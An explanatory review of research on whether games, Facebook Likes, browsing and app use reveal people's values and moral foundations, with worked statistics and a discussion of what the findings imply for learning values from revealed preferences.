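# Can Digital Behaviour Reveal a Person's Values? Evidence from Games, Likes and Words, and What It Means for Learning Values from Revealed Preferences

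## Values, digital traces and how prediction is scored

A digital trace is a record that a person leaves by using a device or service, such as a move in a game, a like, a post, a website visit or time spent in an app. Researchers have used such records to predict people's age, gender and personality, and a smaller number have tried to predict people's values. Could a computer program work out a person's values from a month of their clicks alone? If so, would that be enough for it to act on the person's behalf, choosing their news or spending their money as they would want?

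Psychologists and computer scientists have directly tested whether digital behaviour predicts a person's values. Value learning, a part of AI research, tries to build systems that can act on someone's behalf by finding out what people value, so that programmers don't have to write the values in by hand. Both lines of work depend on what counts as a value, and researchers have measured at least four different things and called them values.

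### Four things to measure

Basic human values are broad life goals that a person ranks by importance. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, lists ten: self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and challenge), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by social standards), power (control over people and resources), security (safety and stability), conformity (holding back impulses that would upset others), tradition (respect for the customs of one's culture or religion), benevolence (the welfare of people one is close to) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature).

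Schwartz arranges the ten values in a circle. One act can serve two neighbouring values, but pursuing a value gets in the way of those on the opposite side. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (power and achievement) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism sits between openness to change and self-enhancement.

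Researchers can test the circle by checking whether anything that correlates with one value correlates less and less with the others as one moves around the circle in either direction. Religiosity usually fits this pattern, with its highest correlation for tradition and its lowest for hedonism. The ten scores that researchers try to predict from digital traces are therefore not independent. A browsing habit that marks out people high in tradition should also mark out, more weakly, people high in conformity and people low in hedonism. Schwartz and colleagues later divided the same circle into 19 narrower values, and *Measuring the refined theory of individual values* (2022) found all 19 in the predicted order in answers from 49 cultural groups.

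To measure these values, researchers show respondents short portraits of other people and ask how much each person resembles them. One hedonism item, for example, describes a woman to whom having a good time matters. Some people rate everything as important, but any act tends to serve some values at the expense of others, and Schwartz (2022) argues that the trade-off among them guides behaviour. Researchers therefore often adjust each rating for the person's own average, to measure how much each value matters to that person relative to the others.

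Moral foundations are narrower than values because they cover only moral concerns. The original theory has five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care and fairness protect individuals, and the other three hold groups together. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) describes the 30-item questionnaire that most research has used. In one half, respondents rate how much various considerations matter to them when they decide whether something is right or wrong. One fairness item, for example, is whether some people were treated differently from others. In the other half, respondents agree or disagree with moral statements. Atari and colleagues have since split fairness into equality and proportionality, making six foundations, because they found that wanting equal shares and wanting rewards to match effort are different concerns.

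A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods. In *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021) measured sacred values about gun control and abortion by asking, for example, whether people felt they should not give up their position on gun control, whatever they might gain by it. They distinguish this from moral conviction, the sense that a position rests on one's core beliefs about right and wrong, but the two overlap a good deal, with correlations from 0.53 to 0.72 across the six studies. In *Measuring Morality in Videogames Research*, Ryan, Formosa and colleagues describe an older survey in which people state how much money they would need to kick a dog hard in the head, with answers from nothing, through a million dollars, to never for any amount. Answering "never" differs in kind from naming a high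 price, and people seldom get the chance to give that answer through everyday clicks, because nobody is offering them a trade.

Moral identity is how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. In *The Self-Importance of Moral Identity*, Aquino and Reed (2002) first asked 228 business students to list the qualities of a moral person, then merged the answers into 19 traits and kept the nine that at least 30% of the students had named: caring, compassionate, fair, friendly, generous, helpful, hardworking, honest and kind. Respondents picture someone with these traits and then rate statements such as "being like this is an important part of who I am" (paraphrased).

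Several of the other items in EMERGE's *Moral Identity*, an entry in a catalogue of survey measures, are a problem for trace research. They are statements that the respondent's hobbies, clothes, purchases, books and magazines show them to be such a person. A model that predicts those answers from a record of what people read and buy would partly be matching two descriptions of the same behaviour. The items about how much being such a person matters to the respondent are a cleaner test.

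### Preferences, traits and political opinions

A preference ranks particular options, such as the train over the car, while a value applies across situations. One seldom maps directly onto the other. People may order the same vegetarian dish because they care about animals, worry about their heart, want to fit in with the table, or like lentils. Schwartz adds that people are rarely aware of their values in everyday decisions, and become aware of them mainly when an action has conflicting implications for things they cherish. If that is right, most of what a browser logs comes from moments when the person was not weighing values.

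A personality trait describes how someone tends to think, feel and act, while a value is something the person considers important, whether or not they act on it. In *Personality Traits and Personal Values*, Parks-Leduc, Feldman and Bardi (2015) point out that someone without creative habits lacks the trait of creativity but can still value it highly. They pooled 60 studies to correlate five major traits with Schwartz's ten values. After correction for measurement error, only two of the 50 correlations exceeded 0.50: agreeableness with benevolence (0.61) and openness to experience with self-direction (0.52). Emotional stability had no significant link to any value. The better-known research on digital traces predicts personality, and its success does not show that values can be predicted too. Traits should be easier to predict, because a trait is already a summary of behaviour.

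Political opinions are attitudes to specific issues and parties, and they too are only loosely related to values. Lönnqvist and Ilmarinen (2024), in *Basic personal values and vote choice in 20 European countries*, compared the values of 20,464 people with expert ratings of the parties they had voted for. Values shared 8% of their variance with a party's position on cultural issues and 4% with its position on economic ones, equivalent to correlations of about 0.28 and 0.20. These correlations are small even though voting is a deliberate act with some moral weight, which makes them a useful reference for how well a list of websites might be expected to predict values.

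Politics can also mislead in the other direction. Atari and colleagues note that conservatives in the United States tend to score higher than liberals on loyalty, authority and purity, while liberals tend to score slightly higher on care and fairness. A model that has only learned which news sites lean left or right could therefore predict moral foundation scores better than chance without detecting anything about people beyond their party.

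### The standard study

Most trace studies collect people's digital traces, give the same people a questionnaire, fit a model that predicts the answers from the traces, and test it on people whose data weren't used to fit it. *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017) is a good example. Its sample of 7,633 Americans matched the census fairly well on income, education and region, but included few people under 25 and few Hispanic participants. Of these, 5,008 let the researchers log a month of desktop browsing, and 2,625 did the same for a month of phone use. To protect privacy, the log kept only the names of websites, so it recorded a visit to a newspaper's site but not which article the person read.

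The usage data formed a table with one row for each participant and one column for each website or app that anyone in the sample had used. Each cell recorded how often that participant had used that site or app. Participants also filled in the five-foundation moral questionnaire and one of Schwartz's portrait questionnaires. Kalimeri and colleagues then split every score at the median, labelled the upper half High and the lower half Low, and fitted a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of hundreds of simple decision trees.

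For the held-out test, they divided the participants into five groups, fitted the model on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating until each group had been tested once. This step is essential because, with thousands of websites and only a few thousand people, a flexible model will always find some combination of sites that fits the people it was fitted on.

This design treats people's questionnaire answers as correct. Kalimeri and colleagues call them "ground truth" and used no outside judges. If a model's prediction from the traces differs from a person's answers, it counts as wrong, even if the person was flattering themselves. The score therefore measures only how well the model predicts self-description. Ryan and colleagues warn that people shade their answers on moral matters towards what others approve of, and that they may act differently in a real situation than they expect to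 in an imagined one. Noise in the questionnaires also limits the score that even a perfect model could reach.

Another drawback of the median split is that it compares people with each other, since "high" means above the sample median. A program acting for someone would need to know how that person ranks their own values. Someone may be in the upper half for both benevolence and achievement, and the two labels don't show which value they would put first if a friend fell ill the night before a deadline.

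### Reading the scores

Studies report their results using two main measures. One is correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. Its square gives the share of variance the two sets have in common, so a correlation of 0.30 means they share 9% of their variance.

AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", suits High and Low labels. It is the probability that the model ranks a random High person above a random Low person, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Kalimeri and colleagues prefer it to the percentage of correct answers because many attributes are unevenly split. For example, only 7.9% of their participants smoked, so a model that labels everybody a non-smoker is right 92% of the time, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

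For a median split, one can convert between the two using the normal approximation below. It assumes that the model's outputs form a bell curve of the same width in each group, and that the outputs and the questionnaire scores are jointly normal. Real scores are less smoothly distributed.

Start with the gap between the average High person and the average Low person, in standard deviations of the model's output. The difference between two randomly drawn people has a spread √2 times as wide as that of one person, so

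gap = √2 × z(AUROC),

where z(AUROC) is the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area below it. For an AUROC of 0.60, z is 0.253 and the gap is 0.36. To classify people, put the cutoff halfway between the two averages. Each group's average then lies 0.18 standard deviations on the correct side, which puts about 57% of its members there too.

The correlation comes from comparing this gap with the one on the questionnaire. When a researcher cuts a bell curve at its median, the two halves have averages 1.60 standard deviations apart. A model whose output correlates with the questionnaire at *r* reproduces roughly the fraction *r* of that distance, and 0.36 divided by 1.60 is about 0.22. This shortcut drifts a little for stronger models. Under joint normality the exact relation is

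*r* = √2 × sin(90° × (AUROC − 0.5)).

| AUROC | Gap between groups (standard deviations) | Correctly classified | Correlation with questionnaire score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 57% | 0.22 |
| 0.67 | 0.62 | 62% | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 82% | 0.83 |

In a large sample, an AUROC of 0.60 is clearly better than chance, but it means only seven more correct classifications per hundred people than flipping a coin, and about 5% of the variance explained. That could be worth money to an advertiser who wants a slightly more receptive audience, but it is close to useless for deciding anything about one person. A model with an AUROC of 0.67 still misclassifies 38 people in a hundred, and one with an AUROC of 0.90 misclassifies nearly one in five.

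The percentage correct counts all errors equally, although errors near the median matter less than errors at the extremes. On a bell curve, 38% of people lie within half a standard deviation of the median, where someone labelled High differs little from someone labelled Low. The correlation is therefore often the fairer summary.

### With labels and without

Trace studies train models on labelled examples. Kalimeri and colleagues had both browsing records and questionnaire answers for their participants, so their model could predict values from browsing without an account of why the two are related. If visitors to a genealogy site tend to score high on tradition, the model can use that correlation, whatever its cause.

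A system that learns from revealed preferences, meaning preferences inferred from what a person chooses, has data on behaviour but no labels for the values behind it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the best-known technical version, the system looks for a reward function, a rule that scores how good each outcome is, that the person seems to be pursuing. It never receives the true reward function for even one person. Its designers must therefore assume how choices relate to values, for example that people mostly pick what they value most, and the result is only as reliable as that assumption.

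If someone opens a gambling app every night, a model trained with labels can be used to estimate, from other gamblers' answers, whether such people tend to rank hedonism high or security low. Without labels, whether a system treats the same nightly sessions as a sign that the person values gambling or is failing to stop depends entirely on its designers' assumption.

A weak result from a labelled study is therefore more informative about value learning than a strong one. If a model trained on thousands of questionnaires still predicts stated values poorly, that suggests the traces hold little about those values that such a model can use, and removing the questionnaires adds no information. A strong score leaves open whether anyone could have reached it without the questionnaires. A system trained without them may still predict the gambler's next session very well, because that prediction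 is scored against what the gambler does next, not against a questionnaire.

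## Controlled experiments: simple games and offers of money for a value

A browsing log records what someone clicked, but not what else they could have done at that moment or what they would have given up by doing it. In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the options and payoffs, which are the same for everyone, and the record of each player's behaviour is a short list of moves.

Kim, Iyer and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Values from Simple Game Play*, tested whether a person's moves in simple games can reveal aspects of their sacred values or moral identity. They used repeated matrix games, in which each player picks a move and the combination of moves determines the points in each round. Their abstract reports correlations that are "often counterintuitive on the surface" but make sense on deeper analysis. It doesn't list the sample size, the coefficients, or which moves correlated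 with which values, so it is evidence that some link exists but not of how strong the link is. Kalimeri and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, say the study found "several associations" and also give no figures.

A correlation is also a weaker result than a held-out test. If a researcher compares ten features of play with ten questionnaire scores, about five of the hundred correlations will pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance.

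### One payoff table, three motives

Counterintuitive correlations are to be expected in these games because players can make the same move for different reasons. The table below shows the points in a prisoner's dilemma, with the player's own first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

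In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, but if both defect, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating.

Now suppose that after every round there is a 90% chance of another, so the game lasts ten rounds on average. For simplicity, suppose also that the player chooses either to always cooperate or to always defect. The partner is either forgiving, and always cooperates, or grim, and cooperates until the player defects, then defects in every later round. Cooperating earns an average of 30 points with either partner. Defecting earns an average of 50 with a forgiving partner but only 14 with a grim one (5 in the first round, then 1 in each of an average of nine more).

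A calculating player wants the highest expected score. If *q* is the chance that the partner is grim, defecting earns 50 − 36*q* on average and cooperating earns 30, so this player cooperates when *q* is above 0.56. A cautious player wants to avoid the worst result, which is 14, so they cooperate even if a grim partner is unlikely. A kind player counts each of the partner's points as worth a fraction *w* of one of their own. Even if they know the partner is forgiving, cooperating is worth 30 + 30*w* to them and defecting is worth 50, so they cooperate when *w* is above two thirds.

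A kind player, a calculating player and a cautious player can all produce the same log of unbroken cooperation. More rounds of the same game will not distinguish them, but a different game might. If the experimenter announces that the next round is the last, nobody can retaliate afterwards, so the calculating and cautious players defect while the kind one still cooperates.

Defection is just as ambiguous, because people who care a lot about fairness might defect more than others to punish cheats, or less because they keep their side of a bargain. A researcher could explain either result after seeing it, so a coherent explanation for a surprising correlation is weak evidence until the same correlation turns up in a new group of players.

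Experimenters can design games that remove some motives. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots and told them that the robots followed the grim strategy, so players didn't have to guess what their partner would do and had no human partner to be kind to. They also varied the chance of another round, which made cooperation profitable in some games and not in others. This let them sort play into six categories that an ordinary log of moves would not separate, including optimal play, a bias towards or against cooperation, and strategic mistakes.

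### Stated morals and economic games

Games that isolate a motive are a fairer test of questionnaires. Capraro and Rodriguez Lara (2025) compared two games in two studies with 2,572 people in total. In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. In the impunity game, a responder who rejects the offer loses only their own share, so the proposer has no need to make a generous offer to avoid rejection, as they might in the ultimatum game. One study related play to answers on the moral foundations questionnaire, and the other tried to change play through moral persuasion. Both found evidence that moral preferences affect what proposers do.

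It is harder to say what these preferences are about. *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) argues that people in experiments want to follow their own norms about what is right, beyond the monetary consequences. According to the paper, this fits the experiments better than economists' long-standing explanation of generosity to anonymous strangers, which assumes that people care about others' payoffs as well as their own.

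The experiment in *Do the right thing* separates the two accounts. One player in a group of three chooses between 13 units for everyone (39 in total) and 15 for themselves with 13 and 23 for the others (51 in total). People who gave more in other games leaned towards whichever option the wording presented as the moral one. If they had simply liked equality or large totals, they should have leaned towards the same option however it was described. Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (2013), in *Morals Matter in Economic Games*, likewise shifted people's decisions by framing the overall goal of the experiment to activate a particular moral motive.

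This complicates inverse reinforcement learning. A reward function that scores only how many units each player gets can't fit the choices of someone who picks the equal split under one description and the larger total under another. The designers would have to include the description among the things the person cares about, but a log of moves and payoffs doesn't contain it.

People may also act generously because others expect it. In *Moral hypocrisy in economic games*, Caviola and Faulmüller (2014) review studies in which generosity fell when the relevant people could not observe the choice and expectations of good behaviour were lower. They conclude that people mainly pursue their own interest as long as they can still appear fair, even to themselves. This is a strong reading, because the drop could also come from people who sincerely follow a norm but think it applies less in that setting.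 Under either explanation, people's choices in an observed game partly reflect the fact that they are being watched.

Answers to moral dilemmas also do not reliably predict how someone will treat a stranger. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* compared answers to a version of the trolley problem, which asks whether to sacrifice one person to save several, with behaviour in small paid games. In one game, a player could give a partner 20 cents, which became 60, and the partner could then return any part of the 60. People who refused the sacrifice on principle were less generous and trustworthy than others expected.

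Games can reveal stable differences between people when researchers design them to do so. Using a modified trust game, van Baar, Chang and Sanfey showed in *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making* that different people spontaneously and consistently follow different moral strategies when deciding how to repay trust. van Leeuwen and Alger (2021) estimated individual preferences from play in several social dilemmas and found that two types, neither of them simply "moral" or "selfish", described their subjects well. Both types showed what they call Kantian morality, which gives weight to what would happen if everyone acted the same way, but one combined it with a dislike of inequality and the other with spite.

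*Capturing contextual morality* proposes having people play small economic games on their phones over long periods, so that AI systems can adapt to each user's moral values. Repeated games in varied settings would address some of the problems above better than a single session. But they would still measure how someone divides small sums, which is a small part of what most people mean by their values.

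### Moral choices in video games

Video games offer richer choices, such as whether to rescue a stranger or betray a friend, and they log every one. In *Mirrored morality* (2012), 75 participants completed the moral foundations questionnaire and then played the first act of *Fallout 3*, a role-playing game, while researchers recorded their decisions. Most made moral choices, and *It's Double Edged* describes their decisions as similar to those on the questionnaire. For *A massively moral game*, 138 players of the *Mass Effect* series reported whether they had taken the heroic or the antiheroic path the first time they played. Of the five moral foundations, only care predicted the path. The study compares two self-reports, with no record of the participants' actual play.

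A more controlled test gave a weaker result. In *(A)morally Demanding Game*, Hodge, Taylor and McAlaney (2019) built a game with six scenarios, one for each of five foundations and one for liberty, and analysed the choices of 101 students. The questionnaire scores together explained about 5% of the variance in how moral the choices were, and the model was not statistically significant, although its coefficient for care was. Gaming history explained about 30%. For example, players who liked evil characters in other games or had played more genres made fewer moral choices.

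This doesn't prove that values have little effect on play, because most students made the same choices, which left little variation for a questionnaire to predict. They chose the moral option in 5.19 of the six scenarios on average, and 96% did so in the care scenario. Commercial games have a similar problem. *Moral Minds in Gaming*, which analysed worldwide player statistics from *Detroit: Become Human*, a story-driven game about androids, classed 73% of its decisions as morally relevant and found that players tended to choose the moral option. A learning system would need scenarios in which people with different values choose differently. In Hodge and colleagues' game, the loyalty and authority scenarios came closest to this, with roughly three in ten players breaking the norm.

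Players also tend to play a good character the first time and try evil ones later, according to *You're Just Gonna Be Nice*. A system that took both logs at face value would infer that the player's morals had reversed, when the player may only have wanted to see the other half of the game. Some games also score morality. In *The Great Fire*, described in Neuroscience News' *Gaming Our Morality*, each choice is labelled good or evil and an on-screen meter shows the running total. About one player in ten will do anything to win, and a player who picks good options to fill the meter may also be trying to win.

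*Design Bioethics* defends games as a way to study moral choice, citing studies in which most players said they decided as they would in real life, and in which self-reported moral values predicted their choices. These studies are reasonable evidence that many players take the story seriously, but they don't establish how closely people's actions, even in a simulation, match what they judge to be right. In *Simulating Moral Actions*, people who acted out dilemmas through a robotic device sacrificed one person to save more in 54% of cases. In a comparison condition without the device, participants called the sacrifice right in 33% of cases and said they would do it in 41%.

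### Paying people to disown their statements

Players in these games never have to give up anything they hold sacred. Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012), in *The price of your soul*, came closer by offering people real money to sign a document that contradicted their stated values. They could not ethically pay anyone to act against such a value, so they used integrity as a proxy. They reasoned that someone who truly holds human life sacred should refuse even to sign a statement that they would kill an innocent person.

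The study had 43 adult participants, 32 of them in a brain scanner. Those in the scanner first read 124 statements, one at a time. The statements formed 62 opposing pairs, on topics ranging from pet preference ("You are a dog person") to belief in God and willingness to kill. The same participants then chose one statement from each pair. After that, they were asked about hypothetical offers of money, such as whether any sum would get them to disavow their belief in God for the rest of their lives.

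The real auction came last, outside the scanner, and participants learned about it only just before it began. For each statement they had chosen, they could name a price from $1 to $100 or opt out. If they named a price, they rolled dice to produce a number up to 100. If the number was above their price, they sold the statement for that many dollars, and the opposite statement went into the document they had to sign.

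This procedure gives people a reason to name their true minimum. Suppose someone would accept $30. If they ask for $50 and the roll is 40, they miss a sale they would have welcomed. If they ask for $10 and the roll is 20, they must go through with a sale they would regret.

Participants offered to sell 58.6% of their statements on average, ranging from 8.1% to all of them. Most responses were either a price of $1 or a refusal to sell. Participants most often refused to sell statements about the sanctity of human life, especially children's lives, and readily sold their preference for Coke or Pepsi. When 28 of the scanned participants repeated the choices 6 to 14 months later, they made the same choice for 96.4% of the statements they had refused to sell. They gave right and wrong as the reason for 73.2% of those choices, but for only 27.8% of the choices they had been willing to sell.

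Berns and colleagues used the scans to test whether people treat a sacred value as a rule or as something of very high worth. If they treat it as something of very high worth, brain regions that track worth should respond to it most strongly. The researchers compared activity during the first reading, before anyone had made a choice or heard about money. Statements that people later refused to sell produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction, a region linked to moral judgement, and in the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies linked to retrieving rules. Statements that people later put up for sale produced more activity in parietal regions linked to weighing costs and benefits. The difference in the prefrontal region remained after the researchers excluded all statements that involved a legal prohibition.

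The researchers call this strong evidence that people process sacred values as rules. The timing is a strength, since the offer of money can't have caused the difference. But each of these regions is active in many kinds of thinking, so activity there doesn't show what a person was thinking, and the comparison rests on 31 people. There was no significant difference in the orbitofrontal cortex, which the researchers had linked to cost-benefit choices. The scans fit the idea that people look up a rule, but they don't establish that no sum of money would change the answer.

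### What a refusal shows

A person's price is the smallest sum they would accept. Someone who sells at $40 has a price of at most $40. But if someone refuses every offer up to $100, we learn only that $100 is not enough. Their price could be $101 or a million dollars, or they might have no price at all. A higher limit would distinguish some of these cases, but every real experiment has a largest offer, and the same uncertainty remains for anyone who refuses it.

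Berns and colleagues address this objection by noting that, among the people who named prices, fewer chose amounts closer to $100. They infer that a higher limit would not have made much difference. But this decline describes only the people who were willing to sell. Those who refused may be a separate group with prices in the thousands, and a gap between the two groups would produce the same pattern.

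The stakes were also lower than the $100 limit suggests. Participants received the average over all their statements, sold and unsold. With 62 statements, a sale at $50 added about 81 cents to the final payment, and a sale at $100 added $1.61. Berns and colleagues acknowledge the low value per item, although they told participants to price each statement on the full $1 to $100 scale. Anyone who worked this out knew they were refusing at most $1.61 per statement, and many people would turn that down to avoid signing something false, even if they didn't hold the value in question sacred.

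A sale is also hard to interpret because the signature was not binding. A devout person could sign, take the money and still go to church on Sunday. The auction measures the price at which people will sign something they don't mean, which may be far lower than the price at which they would give up the value itself.

### Asking for a price on paper

Questionnaires avoid the spending limit because nobody has to pay. The Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale, the survey with the item about kicking a dog, lists five violations for each foundation. *Omission and Compromise* (Di Battista, Pivetti and colleagues, 2020) gives examples such as renouncing one's citizenship or receiving a blood transfusion from a child molester.

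Di Battista and colleagues tried an Italian translation on 23 psychology students, who objected that many items described crimes or cruelty that almost anyone would refuse, and that items about national founders meant little to Italians. An item that almost everyone refuses does little to distinguish people, as does a heroic choice that almost every player makes in a video game. For their own scale, the researchers instead asked 224 Italians how much money they would take to neglect a moral norm. Left-wing and centrist respondents refused more often on care and fairness than on loyalty, authority and purity. Left-wing respondents were also more willing than the others to accept money to neglect norms of loyalty, authority and purity.

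Di Battista and colleagues describe an earlier Italian study in which the price scale and the ordinary moral foundations questionnaire produced quite different patterns. On the price scale, centrist voters stood out as unwilling to trade, but their questionnaire answers didn't show this. A model trained to predict scores on one measure might therefore do badly on the other, even though both are supposed to measure the same moral concerns.

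Refusing a hypothetical offer also costs a person no money. In Berns and colleagues' study, the statements that people said they wouldn't give up for money were largely the ones they refused to sell, but for every pair of statements, more people put their answer up for sale than had said they would take money. Part of that gap may come from the questions, since disavowing God for life is a much bigger concession than signing a page.

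Martel and colleagues studied people's positions on guns and abortion. A graded scale of how non-negotiable people considered their position predicted their stated willingness to fight and die for the cause better than a yes-or-no question did. Identity fusion, the feeling of being one with a cause, predicted it even better. Participants reported this willingness on a questionnaire, so the studies don't show that people who call a value non-negotiable would make real sacrifices for it.

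Even a refusal that seems absolute can depend on what is offered in return. Di Battista and colleagues cite research in which opposition to selling human organs fell substantially once people heard that the trade would save many lives. These people may have been unwilling to exchange a body part for money but willing to allow a market if it protected life, which they also held sacred. A system that took "never for any amount" as a refusal of every trade, rather than only of trades for money, would misread them.

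A game played for points contains none of these trades. In the payoff table above, a person who would never renounce their religion and a person who would do it for $50 face the same four cells, none of which involves religion or money. If their moves differ, the cause is something else that goes with religious commitment, such as trust in strangers or a habit of following rules. Kim and colleagues' correlations with sacred values, whatever their size, must come from such indirect links. With more rounds, a researcher could measure those links more precisely, but the player would still not be offered money to give up a value.

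## Likes, browsing histories and app use

When people use their phones and computers, they make many choices about news, music, worship and shopping for their own reasons, which they don't do in a points game. Each choice is a weak clue to what someone values, so researchers have looked for ways to combine thousands of them into one prediction.

### From a table of Likes to a prediction

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) bases its predictions on Facebook Likes, which users click to show that they approve of a page about a product, a musician, a book or almost anything else. Its 58,466 American volunteers used myPersonality, a Facebook app that collected personality test scores along with people's Likes and profiles.

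The researchers first built a table with a row for each volunteer and a column for each of 55,814 pages. A cell held 1 if the person had liked the page and 0 if not. Only about 10 million cells, or three in every thousand, held a 1.

Next they compressed the table with singular value decomposition, a standard technique for finding sets of pages that tend to attract the same people. It replaced the 55,814 columns with 100 new ones, called components. Each component gives every page a weight, and a person's score on it is essentially the sum of the weights of the pages they liked. Suppose two gospel singers share most of their fans, and one component gives each singer a weight of 0.7 and every other page a weight near zero. Someone who liked one singer scores about 0.7, and someone who liked both scores about 1.4. The model can then learn about gospel fans in general, which helps when few people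 in the sample liked either singer.

The last step was an ordinary regression. For a number such as age, the model is

predicted age = *a* + *b*₁*C*₁ + *b*₂*C*₂ + … + *b*₁₀₀*C*₁₀₀,

where each *C* is the person's score on one component, and the regression picks *a* and the *b*s that best fit people whose age it has. For a yes-or-no attribute, logistic regression turns a similar sum into a probability. Kosinski and colleagues scored each model with a rotating held-out test, dividing the volunteers into ten groups.

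The models predicted demographics very well, with an AUROC of 0.95 for telling African Americans from white Americans, 0.93 for gender, 0.85 for telling Democrats from Republicans and 0.82 for telling Christians from Muslims. Predicted age correlated with real age at 0.75. Personality was harder to predict, with correlations of 0.43 for openness, 0.40 for extraversion and 0.30 or less for the other three major traits.

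The model could tell the Democrat from the Republican in 85% of pairs with one person from each party, which the abstract describes as 85% of cases. By the normal approximation given earlier, it would correctly identify the party of about 77% of individuals.

Most of the useful Likes were indirect clues. Fewer than 5% of the users the researchers classed as gay had liked an explicitly gay page, so the predictions relied on more popular pages that were only moderately indicative, such as Britney Spears. Liking "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence, for no obvious reason. A single Like could also be associated with many attributes. People who liked Hello Kitty tended to be high in openness, low in conscientiousness and slightly younger than average, and they were more likely to be Democrats and African American. A model that uses Hello Kitty to predict openness may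 therefore be partly predicting age or politics. This problem is more serious when researchers try to predict values.

### Personality and values from the same Likes

The best-known result in this field comes from *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015), in which 86,220 volunteers completed a 100-item personality questionnaire. A computer's predictions from Likes correlated with the volunteers' self-ratings at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.49 for Facebook friends who filled in a questionnaire about them. According to Stanford News (2015), only a person's spouse came close to matching the computer.

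These correlations correspond to 31% and 24% of shared variance, so the computer's lead over friends is real but modest. The comparison also favours the computer, because its designers used thousands of examples to fit it to self-ratings, while friends simply gave their opinions. If someone overestimates their own patience, a friend who rates it correctly is scored as less accurate.

Youyou and colleagues answered this objection by checking the personality scores against other facts about people, including substance use, physical health and political attitudes. The computer's scores predicted these better than friends' ratings did, and for some outcomes better than the volunteers' self-ratings. The computer may have picked up something about personality that people miss in themselves. But a personality score computed from Likes can also predict politics or drug use because the Likes reveal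 them directly, as when someone likes a candidate's page.

The same study tested whether Likes predict Schwartz's basic human values. Youyou and colleagues reported those results only in the supplement, and Kalimeri and colleagues describe them as low. This failure is informative because Likes should resemble questionnaire answers more closely than a private browsing log does. Likes were visible to others by default at the time, so someone who liked a charity's page may have been telling friends what they cared about. The researchers also had a very large sample for personality, but their success in predicting traits did not carry over to values.

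### A month of browsing and app use

Kalimeri and colleagues tested how well private behaviour predicts values and moral foundations, using the month of desktop or phone records described earlier. The records included website names, the time people spent on each desktop site, and how long each phone app was open on the screen. People who had visited very few sites provided little data, so the browsing models included only those who had visited at least 30, which left 4,781 desktop users and 2,406 phone users.

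They then fitted separate random forests to each source of data and to phone sites and apps combined. The table shows the AUROC scores from five-fold cross-validation for all five moral foundations, five of the ten basic values and two demographic attributes.

| | Desktop sites | Phone sites | Phone apps | Phone sites and apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Fairness | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
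| Loyalty | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Authority | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Purity | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Universalism | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Tradition | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Hedonism | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Self-direction | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Benevolence | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Age (six bands) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gender | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

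Kalimeri and colleagues highlight the best of four scores for each moral foundation and basic value. These range from 0.58 for fairness to 0.67 for purity among the moral foundations, and they put basic values at around 0.60. Because the scores are noisy, choosing the best of four slightly overstates how well the models predict. Across all ten values, the best scores average 0.59, but no single source averages more than 0.58, and desktop browsing averages 0.57. An AUROC of 0.57 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.16 with the questionnaire, which explains between 2% and 3% of the variance. For benevolence, the model based on phone apps did no better than guessing.

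The desktop and phone columns also cover different people. A quarter of the desktop group were 65 or older, compared with 6% of the phone group, so a gap between their scores may come from differences between the people rather than the devices.

The paper and its published journal version both reverse Schwartz's scheme when describing the values, placing universalism and benevolence under self-enhancement, and power and achievement under self-transcendence. The lists of top predictors suggest that the mistake is only in the text. Using Gmail and Twitter counted towards both achievement and self-enhancement, while using eBay counted against benevolence, universalism and self-transcendence, as one would expect if the researchers had grouped the scores correctly. The mistake hardly affects the main figures, because the best score for both groups was 0.59.

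To test whether more browsing history improves predictions, Kalimeri and colleagues took the 1,210 desktop users who had visited at least 200 different sites and gave the models only part of each person's history, starting with the most visited sites. Accuracy changed little after about 40 sites for moral foundations, values and demographics. This suggests that another month of site names would add little. Accuracy might still improve with more participants, since the training set for this test had fewer than a thousand people, or with records of which pages people read on a site.

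Another explanation for the low scores, from Kalimeri and colleagues, is that people express moral values on particular occasions, often in words, while gender and age affect what they do online every day. The pattern across values supports this. Someone who spends an hour on the phone with a lonely brother shows benevolence but leaves no website in the log. Participants also knew the researchers were recording them, and some may have avoided sites they would normally visit.

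### The words of the songs people like

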